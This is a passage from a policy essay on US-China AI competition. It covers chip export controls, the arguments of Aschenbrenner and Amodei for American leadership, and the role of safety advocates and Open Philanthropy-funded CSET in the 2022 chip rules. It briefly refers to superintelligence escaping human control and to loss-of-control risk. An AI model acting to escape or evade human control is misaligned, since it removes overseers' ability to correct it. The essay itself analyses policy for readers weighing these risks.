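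Silicon Ranch concedes that controls get in the way of engagement with China but argues that the damage is small, partly because different organisations work on each. The think tank RAND, for example, works on controls, while METR, which tests AI models, works with Chinese counterparts. Silicon Ranch ranks controls with engagement first, controls alone second and engagement alone third, and says the same order applies to nuclear weapons. The comparison is too favourable to chip controls, because most countries joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty voluntarily, whereas the United States imposed the chip rules on China.

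Qian describes a problem that is easier to fix. In her account, American researchers told Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and assumed those colleagues would approve. If safety comes to mean keeping chips from China, Chinese researchers will find it harder to argue for safety at home. Advocates can avoid some of this by acknowledging that the controls are a contested political measure.

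### Whether to negotiate before imposing controls

A critic could accept that controls sometimes help and still think Washington should negotiate first. Threatening a restriction may give Washington more leverage than having one already in force, since Beijing can avoid it by agreeing. Talks would also provide some evidence about whether Beijing would hold back if Washington did, and if they failed, Washington could still impose controls later.

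However, delaying controls for open negotiations would give Chinese firms more time to stockpile chips and tools. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bureau's process is slow enough that firms can already learn of new rules and stockpile before they take effect. Negotiations would also have to address the reason for the controls. In 2022 that was officially the Chinese military, so a deal on AI safety wouldn't have satisfied the officials who wrote the rules.

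Invented figures show what the choice depends on. Suppose that controls imposed now are worth +7 units in total, and only +5 if they follow failed talks, because of stockpiling. An agreement is worth +20 whenever it comes. If talks held first have a 30 per cent chance of success, negotiating first is worth

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5.

Washington does better to impose the controls first and negotiate afterwards unless the controls would cut the chance of an agreement from 30 per cent to less than about 19 per cent. The summits of 2026 suggest that the controls don't reduce the chance of modest agreements by much, but the summits aren't evidence about ambitious ones.

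Washington can still choose to negotiate with Beijing before each new restriction, though it is too late to do so for the 2022 rules. The Match Act gives American officials a period to negotiate with allies, then directs the administration to impose the controls on the allies' companies anyway. Washington could set a similar deadline for Beijing, which would limit the time for stockpiling. It would also have to offer something Beijing wants more than additional H200 chips.

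## Warnings about AGI's stakes and calls for a government project

Safety advocates have tried to convince officials of two things about AGI. The first is that it could be catastrophic, because nobody knows how to keep control of a system far more capable than its makers. The second is that it will determine who holds power, because a country with AGI could outproduce and outfight one without it.

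People often warn about AGI's dangers and its strategic importance together. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk about the Defense Department, warned that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped human control and that AGI could be decisive for nations. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University's website, calls for a philosophy of war that would let the "Free World" win the AGI race and avert the risks the winner would still face.

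A warning about AI's dangers can also draw attention to what a country could gain by building it first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in January 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that he doubted its political systems were mature enough to wield it. An official worried about China could read that phrase as a description of what the winner of the race would get.

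### How a warning becomes a reason to race

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies already have the mandate, budgets and habits to protect the country from rivals, but few officials are responsible for keeping AI under human control. Officials also keep seeing what AI can do as new models come out, whereas a catastrophic loss of control has never happened.

An official can fully believe the first message and still act only on the second, because a country can speed up alone but can't remove the danger alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official puts the chance of an AGI disaster at 10 per cent. Slowing down at home would cut that only to 9 per cent, because other countries would carry on. It would also raise the chance of losing to China from 20 to 50 per cent. Slowing down then makes sense only if a disaster is more than 30 times as bad as losing, so an official who thinks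 it is ten times as bad would race.

The calculation changes if Beijing would slow down too. If joint restraint cut the chance of disaster to 4 per cent and left the chance of losing the race at 20 per cent, the official should prefer it however bad losing is. A warning of catastrophe is therefore a much stronger argument for restraint if it comes with a way to restrain both countries.

An official who is sure that somebody will build AGI, and who trusts American engineers more than Chinese ones, may see AGI's danger as a reason for the US to build it first.

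### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness* reaches roughly that conclusion. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, gives its release date as 4 June 2024 and thinks its case for AGI by 2027 depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny. In the last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that there are real dangers we can't manage by improvising. He also mentions doing well from a large bet on Nvidia in 2023, so he has profited from the boom he forecasts.

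The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* contains the case for American leadership:

1. Superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the 1991 Gulf War a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years routed Iraq's huge army in a hundred hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against nuclear weapons, because drones and better sensors could find hidden submarines and missiles.
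2. China could compete once its leaders took AGI seriously. It can make adequate chips, it builds power stations much faster than the United States, and it could steal American algorithms or the finished models.
3. A close race would leave nobody time for safety. With a lead of two years, America could give up six months to check its systems in the middle of an intelligence explosion. With a lead of two months, it couldn't.
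4. A treaty couldn't replace the lead. Governments that took the danger seriously would also see the prize, and either could break out of the agreement and win within months.
5. Once America was clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits, and would accept limits on its own AI.

The second step depends on whether China races to AGI. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should assume that it will, but he doesn't claim that it was racing in 2024.

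The fourth step is that nobody can take in the first message without the second. This may well be true, but governments that have heard both won't necessarily race. They might still prefer joint restraint if each could check on the other, as in the official's calculation above. Aschenbrenner's real objection to joint restraint is that a country could gain too much by cheating. He contrasts AI with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little.

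The timing of the fifth step is a problem because China would have the most reason to attack American data centres just when its defeat became certain. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and hopes the deal would prevent it, whereas the MAIM proposal would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. China would also have to trust the United States to keep its promise even though it no longer needed China's consent.

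In *IV. The Project* he predicts that the US government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers might "voluntarily" merge, and the government might work with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than sending soldiers to take them over. A few hundred researchers might move to a secure site. He wants this because, he argues, companies can't defend themselves against a determined Chinese spying effort, their chief executives shouldn't command what amounts to a weapon, and competing firms would struggle to agree to use their lead to work on safety.

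Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, but he also calls the government project the only sane option and thinks an earlier start would be better, so an official could easily take this as advice. Better security, which is part of that advice, would reduce the danger even if China never raced, because it would also keep powerful models from North Korea and criminals. But the security measures might slow American developers, because they would involve strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff.

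### Amodei's entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei offers a different route to American leadership as his "current guess". He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. Its members would secure their supply chains, build quickly and keep chips and chipmaking tools from adversaries. They would use AI for military superiority and share its other benefits with countries that supported them. Eventually, their adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

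Amodei relies on companies and democratic governments working closely together, and he doesn't call for a single government project. His reasons are mainly political. He wants to stop autocracies from overpowering democracies and from using AI to oppress their own people. He assumes in this part of the essay that other things have gone well, so the passage isn't a plan for preventing loss of control of AI.

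Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, rejects the entente strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He thinks it would harm American security whatever one's politics, because a coalition gains nothing by building superintelligence first if nobody can control it. Amodei could answer that the lead would give the coalition time to solve that problem. Anthropic has since argued that the chances of engaging China on safety are best if America defends its advantage in computing power. Amodei's answer depends on somebody using the lead to work on safety, which was also the weak point in the case for chip controls.

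*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which a country arms to defend itself but its rival takes this as preparation for an attack. It adds that Americans should ask whether China is aggressive abroad, since an autocracy that keeps to itself does not threaten them. China's claim to Taiwan makes this argument less reassuring, and Amodei counts repression inside China as a harm in itself. But the point about the security dilemma is a good one, because a coalition that seeks "robust military superiority" will look threatening to the country it means to surpass, even if it also offers to share medicines.

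The entente also needs its members to trust Washington. ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* describes how technology executives in 2026 urged leaders at the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, to back an American-led coalition on AI. The Trump administration had just restricted exports of two Anthropic models on national security grounds. This alarmed European governments, and President Macron warned that America could cut off its allies overnight. One dispute doesn't prove that the coalition would fail, but a coalition will struggle to attract other countries if its leader withholds the benefits from its allies.

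### What the commission asked for and what it got

The USCC's call for an AGI programme, the first of its 32 recommendations, came in November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay and a month after Amodei's. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority for multi-year contracts with AI companies, and wanted the Pentagon to treat the project as a national priority. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said the work would go through such contracts and that the commission had left the design to the executive branch (Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025)). The proposal used the Manhattan Project's name and urgency but was closer to a very large procurement programme.

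The public case for the programme contained little evidence that China was racing to AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's statement that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That statement covers a range of technologies, and countries can be level in a technology without racing. The report also referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, which suggests that nobody who knew much about AI had checked the draft.

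Kuiken told Axios that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that America had to be the first mover. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. Both men were repeating the second message, and neither mentioned loss of control in these remarks.

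The commission can only advise. By early December 2026 neither Congress nor the president had announced a government programme to build AGI, and the AI measures in that month's defence package dealt with chips. Private companies still led the work, but the government had begun to treat their models as security assets, as the restrictions on Anthropic showed. Aschenbrenner's forecast is therefore partly right so far, and the period he gave for it has not ended.

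For a donor, the recommendation is better evidence of opinion in Washington than of the size of any effect on the race. Even an unfunded proposal can alarm Beijing, which can't be sure it will stay unfunded.

### Whether a lead would give America control

Both plans assume that a lead in AI would let America set rules for everyone else, but past wars give reason to doubt that. Countries fight most wars with limited aims and resources, and the better-armed side often gives up. The United States spent $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan, but the Taliban, whose technology was far worse, returned to power in 2021. In the Gulf War, the coalition won quickly but left Saddam Hussein in power, and he ruled Iraq for another 12 years.

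In the 1990s the United States had no serious rival, yet it couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. A country that dominates can also drive others to ally against it. A temporary lead becomes a lasting one only if the leader's AI can keep a nearly equal rival from catching up, and nobody knows whether it can.

Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would make victory so easy that a government would need little political will. If he is right about the technology, that would answer the example of Afghanistan. But the winner would still need a way to get other countries to run their laboratories safely without repeatedly threatening them with force. If military superiority brings less influence than he expects, a race provides less safety, even for the country that wins it.

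Aschenbrenner also cites American leadership on nuclear weapons as the only approach shown to work, though he concedes that the world was too lucky in the Cold War. That concession is important because a few peaceful decades don't show that an arrangement is safe. A 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe compounds to about 63 per cent over a century.

### Whether the language does harm

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that the essay helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. The argument draws on Nathan Sears's study of how twentieth-century governments responded to possible threats to humanity. Sears found that governments failed to remove these threats when they put protecting the nation, through force and deterrence, ahead of protecting humanity.

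Officials would probably have seen AGI as a security matter without Aschenbrenner's help, as a defender of his could point out. But advocates can still influence which parts of AI officials treat that way. A government can regard model theft, or AI in nuclear command, as a security threat without regarding every improvement in a Chinese chatbot as one.

Ordinary phrasing can have a similar effect. In August 2023 a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, described several efforts by China to keep its access to chips: smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit, and investing in a domestic industry. Smugglers, internet companies and ministries did these things for different reasons, but the wording presents them as one actor with one plan. It also hides the competition within each country, even though Google, for example, has more reason to worry about Microsoft's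 supply of chips than about Alibaba's.

A company's nationality does matter. A company pays taxes in its home country, obeys its laws and may have to help its army in a war. Governments also shape the industry through subsidies and export rules. So it is reasonable to say that China gains from Alibaba's success, but not to infer from Alibaba's purchases that the Chinese government has decided to race. An advocate can easily avoid this mistake by naming the company or the ministry.

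### Whether the warnings were an own goal

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, complains more broadly in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down announced that AGI was close. He argues that their warnings gave the AI companies free publicity, made them rich, and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival.

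Marcus's main example is a dispute over military use. Amodei resisted letting the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that operate without a human in control. Hegseth then turned to OpenAI, which Marcus says signed a contract full of loopholes. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype.

The example is weaker than the complaint. Hegseth wanted a product that already existed, for uses that have little to do with AGI, and a defence secretary can see that surveillance software is useful without a philosopher's help. Marcus also assumes that the warnings were badly exaggerated, citing a list of language models' failings from the summer of 2025, but such lists quickly go out of date. By January 2026, according to Axios, AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products. If the warnings were roughly accurate, officials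 might have reached the same view by watching the technology.

The most common defence of the advocates is that the power of AI became obvious regardless of their warnings. This is a good defence, but it reduces their credit as well as their blame, and it leaves open how much sooner officials paid attention because of the warnings. If officials paid attention two years earlier, they could have used that time to prepare or to race.

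Other defenders argue that someone who advises a government and believes AGI is near and dangerous would mislead that government by keeping quiet. Part of the safety community did keep its views to itself, and this doesn't seem to have prevented the competition.

Advocates can't honestly deny that AGI would be powerful, but they don't have to add that America must get it first. That is a recommendation, and people with the same beliefs about the technology can reject it. Advocates also choose which officials to brief, how long to spend on each message and what to ask for. So Marcus's criticism applies most to people who stressed the advantages of having AGI to win attention for its dangers, and very little to people who stated both and asked for something that would reduce the dangers.

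### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise that superintelligence would bring decisive power but draw the opposite conclusion. Like Rendall and colleagues, they fear a first strike by the losing side and a loss of control over AI, dangers that both grow as the technology becomes more powerful. They add that a project that put such power in a few hands would threaten the democracy it was meant to protect. They think the two governments face a coordination game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

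This is a serious argument against a government AGI project, because it doesn't depend on doubts about the technology. A supporter of the project can still argue that cheating would be easy. Suppose a secret programme would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead. If inspectors could find it within 3 months, the other country would have at least 9 months to respond, and cheating would be unlikely to succeed. But if the programme needed only 2 months, the inspectors would find it too late.

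Aschenbrenner expects training to require trillion-dollar computing clusters that use as much power as a large country's grid can spare. Such clusters would be hard to hide, but stolen algorithms and gradual efficiency gains would be much harder to detect. A Manhattan-style project would also make inspection more difficult, since one of its purposes would be to keep foreigners out. The two sides disagree mainly about verification, so a donor who finds both partly convincing has good reason to fund research on it.

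### Warnings and restraint in 2026

Most of these criticisms date from a time when the second message seemed to be prevailing. In 2026 some of its proponents began to ask for restraint. In an essay that June, Amodei explained that Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency rules because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too soon might miss them. He now wanted governments to have the power to stop a release. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposal, under which independent assessors would test the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The state could then block a model or have it withdrawn.

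In September Amodei went further and called for slower development across the industry. ICTbusiness reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked at the G7 for an international forum to set testing standards and analyze the risks impartially.

These are changes in what companies ask for, and a company may ask for rules that suit it. But they show that someone can believe both messages and still favour a slowdown, which seems almost impossible if you follow Aschenbrenner's argument about treaties. Amodei's earlier support for an entente didn't commit him to racing under all circumstances.

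The two governments also agreed on their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that September, and by November they were discussing incident warnings and model testing. Safety advocates had wanted such measures for years. The *Qiushi* article suggests that the first message had also reached at least part of the Communist Party.

The order of events is weak evidence that the warnings led to the dialogue. Governments usually spend longer preparing a summit than the few weeks between Amodei's call and the agreement. Both governments also had other reasons to talk, including a trade truce they wanted to keep. Anyone who blames *Situational Awareness* for the commission's recommendation because one followed the other should also credit the later warnings with the dialogue. Testimony from negotiators, or drafts that changed after a briefing, would be better evidence.

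Neither the dialogue nor the commission's recommendation has yet required anyone to give up much. The official in the earlier example would still race if a dozen summits produced only a telephone line, because American restraint alone would still achieve so little. Talks would start to change the official's reasoning once they let each government see whether the other was also holding back.

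## How much safety advocates changed US policy

Blaming safety advocates for a race with China, or crediting them with slowing China down, requires showing that American policy would have been different without them. The strongest evidence of their influence is the October 2022 chip rules, which several people from a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy helped design.

### What counts as influence

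Suppose a researcher at a safety-funded institute favours chip controls, takes a job at the White House and drafts part of the rule that imposes them. She may still have had almost no counterfactual influence, because without her a colleague might have drafted much the same rule a week later.

Advocates often change how likely a policy is to be adopted. An advocate who raises the chance from 60 to 70 per cent is responsible for a tenth of the policy's effect, good or bad. In the running example, tighter chip controls have a total value between −20 and +30 units, so her share is between −2 and +3. Blaming her for the full −20 or crediting her with the full +30 would overstate her influence. She can also make a policy arrive earlier or cover more, in which case her share is the effect of the extra time or coverage.

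When several people push for a policy, their individual shares of the credit may not add up to 100 per cent. If either of two officials could have got a rule through alone, neither has any counterfactual influence, because the other would have got it passed, even though it would have failed if both had been absent. If the rule needed both officials, each could claim full credit, and their claims would add up to 200 per cent. A foundation that funded both should therefore ask what would have happened without the pair.

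### The people who designed the chip rules

The socialist magazine Jacobin called the controls the likely first shot in a new economic cold war. Jacob Davis then argued there in 2023 that longtermists, people who consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority, had strongly influenced the rules since at least 2019. His evidence is mostly a list of people who called for controls and, in some cases, later joined the government.

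Jason Matheny is the most important person on the list. He once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that produced the basic race model, and he has said that officials and scientists neglect the dangers of machine intelligence. He sat on the National Security Commission on AI, led CSET, and in September 2020 urged Congress to work with allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. In 2021 and 2022 he held senior technology and security posts in the White House. Davis points out that advising on the chip rules would have been part of Matheny's job. This is good evidence that he was present during policymaking, but little evidence of what he changed.

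Saif Khan, also at CSET, published repeatedly on chip controls. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) has a section on the security benefits of China's chip dependence. Two months later he told the Senate that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips, and in April 2021 he joined the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Because he proposed the policy publicly before he had any power to carry it out, he is more likely to have influenced it than someone who praised it afterwards.

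Davis also includes Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export controls, but the dates don't fit, because Wolf joined CSET in February 2022 and Biden had approved the controls by early that year. That December, Rasser and Wolf (2022) wrote in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right, which shows only that Wolf agreed with the controls. Davis himself hedges at the end of his article, writing that if the rules are not the direct product of longtermists, they at least bear the stamp of "their enthusiastic approval", which longtermists could have given without influencing the rules.

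The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) has much better evidence, because its reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021 Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and other CSET alumni had taken jobs at the National Security Council and the White House science office. So had Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They turned their published ideas into a plan. Several former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, calls CSET and the commission the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

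Former officials have reasons to exaggerate what they and their friends achieved, and many of these spoke anonymously. But so many describe the same people doing the same work that the group's contribution is hard to doubt. It is less clear how different policy would have been without the group. According to The Wire China, someone had told the group to start work on equipment controls during the transition to Biden's presidency. Perhaps CSET's papers had persuaded a senior person. Or perhaps that person already wanted controls and hired experts who could write them, in which case other experts might have done the job.

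That early instruction covered only chipmaking equipment. The group later extended the plan to AI chips and to foreign companies that might sell them to China. Safety advocates probably made their biggest difference here. The Cairo Review traces the idea of governing AI by restricting compute to people who worried about AI safety, including Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark, whose 2018 report on malicious uses of AI highlighted compute. The chip ban also surprised people who followed the industry closely, which makes it less likely that it would have happened anyway.

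### What the funding shows

Open Philanthropy funded CSET, so it is partly responsible for whatever CSET's staff changed. The grants don't show that the foundation told the staff what to conclude, or that these people would have lacked access to power without its money. Suppose, with invented figures, that CSET raised the chance of the rules by 30 percentage points, and that there was a 50% chance another donor would have funded a similar institute if Open Philanthropy hadn't. The foundation's share is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of the rules' effect, half of CSET's.

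The grants also don't show that everyone at CSET shared the foundation's concern with catastrophic risk. Matheny's concern is on record, but Khan's public case was mainly about national security and democracy, although he also told the Senate that the US should work with China to avoid "races to the bottom". According to The Wire China, the officials who prepared the rules saw themselves as protecting America's lead in AI. A safety foundation can be partly responsible for a policy even if most of the people who carried it out had other reasons.

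### Other causes of the chip rules

American restrictions on Chinese technology companies were tightening before any of this group took office. In 2019 the first Trump administration barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. The ban achieved little, because companies argued that goods shipped from other countries weren't American exports. In 2020 the administration began using the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made anywhere if their production involves American inputs or know-how. This stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from selling to Huawei. The administration also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of ASML's most advanced machines.

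*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the change in US policy up to 2022 as an expansion from restrictions on single firms to controls on the whole field. In *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*, Farrell and Newman (2023) suggest that the US discovered even this weapon by accident. This fits what McGuire told The Wire China, that the commission's researchers saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and the Trump administration had shown how to use it. Without the Huawei case, the CSET group might have had an idea but no legal means of carrying it out. But even if the group had not existed, the next administration would have had those means and plenty of politicians who wanted to use them.

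Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted to use it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes him as a vocal supporter of treating economic policy as a matter of security. Biden asked for narrow chip controls but told his team to "go for the jugular" in the wider technological competition. In September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as semiconductors was no longer enough, and that America needed as large a lead as possible. By then the administration wanted more than the lead of at least two generations that the commission had recommended.

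But the advocates may have had their influence through Sullivan. The Cairo Review claims that former CSET officials heavily influenced his thinking on China and technology controls. If they did, his support counts as part of the advocates' influence, but not if he held these views before he worked with them.

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, is hard to classify for a different reason. In the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), he described the commission's "harsh message" that America was unprepared to compete. He has since warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and effective altruists have argued over whether he is one of them. But his stated reason in 2022 was competition, so safety advocates can be credited with at most part of the commission's influence, even though Matheny was a member. At a later event, recorded in the Aspen Security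 Forum's *The China Challenge*, Schmidt told Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden, that he had done a "good job", but this shows only that Schmidt agreed with him.

China's reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 affected the timing. China sent warships and almost two hundred aircraft towards the island, and a former official told The Wire China that this made steps already under way more urgent. But Biden had made the decision months earlier, so China's reaction can't explain it. At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States shouldn't use against Russia the tool it was already planning to use against China.

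Company lobbying explains the talk of a race much better than it explains the chip rules. The AI Now Institute says technology companies have used the idea of an AI arms race since the mid-2010s to resist a federal privacy law, antitrust reform and an AI accountability bill. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, though one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

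Many of the companies directly affected by the chip controls fought them. The three largest American toolmakers hired a well-connected lobbyist and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies. They cooperated enough to keep a great deal of business in China, whereas Nvidia wanted no limits and was less successful. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as the A800, but three other departments and the White House refused. The controls survived opposition from some of America's most valuable companies, so they had strong support inside the government, whatever its source.

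Given all this, the United States would probably have imposed further controls on chipmaking equipment without any safety advocates. A ban on AI chips in 2022 was much less certain. Suppose the advocates raised the chance of the equipment controls from 80 to 90 per cent and the chance of the chip ban from 30 to 60 per cent, and that each accounts for half of the rules' effect. Their share is then

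0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2,

or a fifth of the good and the harm. These figures are guesses. A share of a twentieth would fit the evidence, and so would a share of a half.

### "When the Chips are Down"

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, gives technology companies the central role in its account. Transformer, whose article draws heavily on the paper, reports that the industry used the race with China to push for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead.

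The research leaves open the possibility that safety advocates influenced US policy. It includes Schmidt, CSET, RAND and Open Philanthropy in a cluster of people and institutions that "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking about AGI. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellowship is another example of presence that doesn't by itself show influence, since a fellow can spend a year in a senator's office without changing a vote.

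This evidence supports little more than the claim that safety advocates appear to have shaped US policy. The companies' influence is similarly uncertain, since the Pentagon might have asked for more AI money without Scale AI's encouragement. According to Transformer, leading officials became much more worried about AGI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the first chip rules. Fear of losing a race to AGI therefore explains the 2023 and 2024 rules better than the original ones.

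Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both Transformer, which Hashim edits, and the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. Readers might suspect that this is why the article mostly blames the companies. The funding is a better reason to question the article's emphasis than its facts, because the article discloses the connection and names the foundation's grants to CSET and RAND.

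### The dispute among effective altruists

After the USCC proposed its AGI programme in November 2024, effective altruists argued on their online forum about how much they were to blame. One participant had heard a rumour that many policy staff connected to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish on China for years, and that several leaders basically agreed with what *Situational Awareness* said about China. The participant gave the rumour about even odds of being true and invited the people concerned, including Matheny, to share their views.

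Another participant, by contrast, remembered CSET as known for opposing escalation. By this account, CSET under Matheny did early research to show that Chinese AI was less advanced than people in Washington believed, and effective altruists helped because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely. The same participant accepted that CSET's support for chip controls was harder to classify. Critics considered the controls a central example of hawkishness, while defenders answered that the controls held China back without moving America closer to AGI.

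Both descriptions of CSET could be accurate. An analyst can believe that China is behind, say so to calm people down, and recommend controls to keep it behind. The disagreement is largely about whether recommending those controls counts as racing, and people's recollections of CSET's reputation can't settle that. Published work by Matheny, Khan and others shows that they favoured export controls, but not that they wanted a crash programme to build AGI.

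A few participants also tried to explain how hawkish views had spread. One thought that people adopted them after moving to Washington because it is risky there to say both that AI will be immensely powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it. If so, Washington also influenced the advocates. An advocate who arrives with moderate views and adopts the local ones has changed policy less than their jobs and publications would suggest.

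Some effective altruists celebrated the chip controls as one of the community's great policy successes. One critic on the forum, who had thought from the start that the controls would worsen the race, took the celebration as a reason to expect future policy work of this kind to do more harm than good. People who claimed credit for the controls can't easily deny responsibility for any harm the controls cause. But campaigners gain donors and prestige from claiming victories, so their claims are weak evidence that their advocacy led to the controls.

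One forum participant searched the list of witnesses who had testified to the USCC for people with links to effective altruism and found only two testimonies, both from CSET. The participant only skimmed them, and thought that neither clearly argued for or against an arms race, though both leaned vaguely towards one. This makes it less likely that safety advocates asked the commissioners for an AGI programme at a hearing. It doesn't rule out influence through private briefings or widely read essays, and the commissioners could certainly have read Aschenbrenner. Others on the forum pointed out that his ideas and some of his mentors came from their community. The community may therefore be partly responsible for his influence, but nobody has shown how much he influenced the commission.

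### The reversal under Trump

The CSET group does not seem to have changed American policy in a way that outlasted its time in government. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the National Security Council directorate that had played a key role in designing the controls. According to The Wire China, it also closed a State Department office that had helped coordinate chip policy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export-control policy and licences. One former official compared this to building a nuclear non-proliferation regime "with no physicists". The administration then allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200. McGuire, who had joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, explained the H200 decision to journalists at a council briefing the next day.

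So the advocates' influence over day-to-day decisions didn't last. Yet the reversal makes it more plausible that they once had such influence, because it suggests that chip policy depends heavily on who holds a few posts. Transformer describes a new set of officials with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, several of whom doubted that AGI was close and wanted the world to run on American technology. But the president changed at the same time as the staff, so this one change of government can't show how much the staff mattered. Trump was willing to trade controls for other things, and Nvidia's chief executive could appeal to him directly.

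The basic controls also survived. Trump's AI Action Plan kept them and recommended new ones on parts for chipmaking equipment, his administration never approved sales of Blackwell chips, and policy began to tighten again in late 2026. Advocates may have made a ban on the best chips the normal policy, so that later officials needed a reason to abandon it. But hostility to China in both parties might have sustained the ban regardless of who wrote it. This second explanation seems slightly more likely, because House Republicans were demanding tougher enforcement in 2023 and a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive helped prompt the November 2026 push.

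Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. The loosening limits both the credit and the blame advocates deserve, but perhaps not equally, because it ends the slowdown without undoing any boost the controls gave to Chinese chipmaking. Suppose the reversal halves both the campaign's direct benefit, from 10 units to 5, and the best possible race effect, from +20 to +10, but leaves the worst at −30. The total value then ranges from −25 to +15, instead of −20 to +30. An advocate whose influence is likely to end with the next election should give extra weight to effects that will outlast it.

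### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful documents would be the Biden transition team's papers on chips. They could show who ordered the work on equipment controls, whether that person had read CSET's reports, and who first proposed adding AI chips. Successive drafts would make the case for Khan's or Chhabra's influence much stronger if AI chips appear only after one of them joined the discussion, and weaker if AI chips were already in the first instruction. Sullivan could say what he believed before he hired the CSET group, but officials who opposed the controls would be more reliable witnesses because they have no reason to claim credit for them.

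A comparison with other technologies might be possible sooner. In the same autumn, Sullivan listed quantum computing, microelectronics and AI as technologies that mattered for national security. If the US restricted quantum exports to China as quickly and broadly as AI chip exports, without a comparable network of safety-funded researchers, it would probably have restricted AI chips without one too.

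Estimating Open Philanthropy's share of the policy change would require evidence of what the foundation expected from its grants to CSET and whether other donors were ready to fund CSET. Named people would need to confirm or deny the rumours about the foundation's policy staff.

Donors could keep a better record of future campaigns by asking independent forecasters, before a campaign starts, how likely the policy is to pass with the campaign and without it, and writing down the answers. In the earlier example, the forecasters would have said 70 per cent with the campaign and 60 per cent without it. Such forecasts could be wrong, but they couldn't be biased by hindsight or by later claims of credit.

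## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

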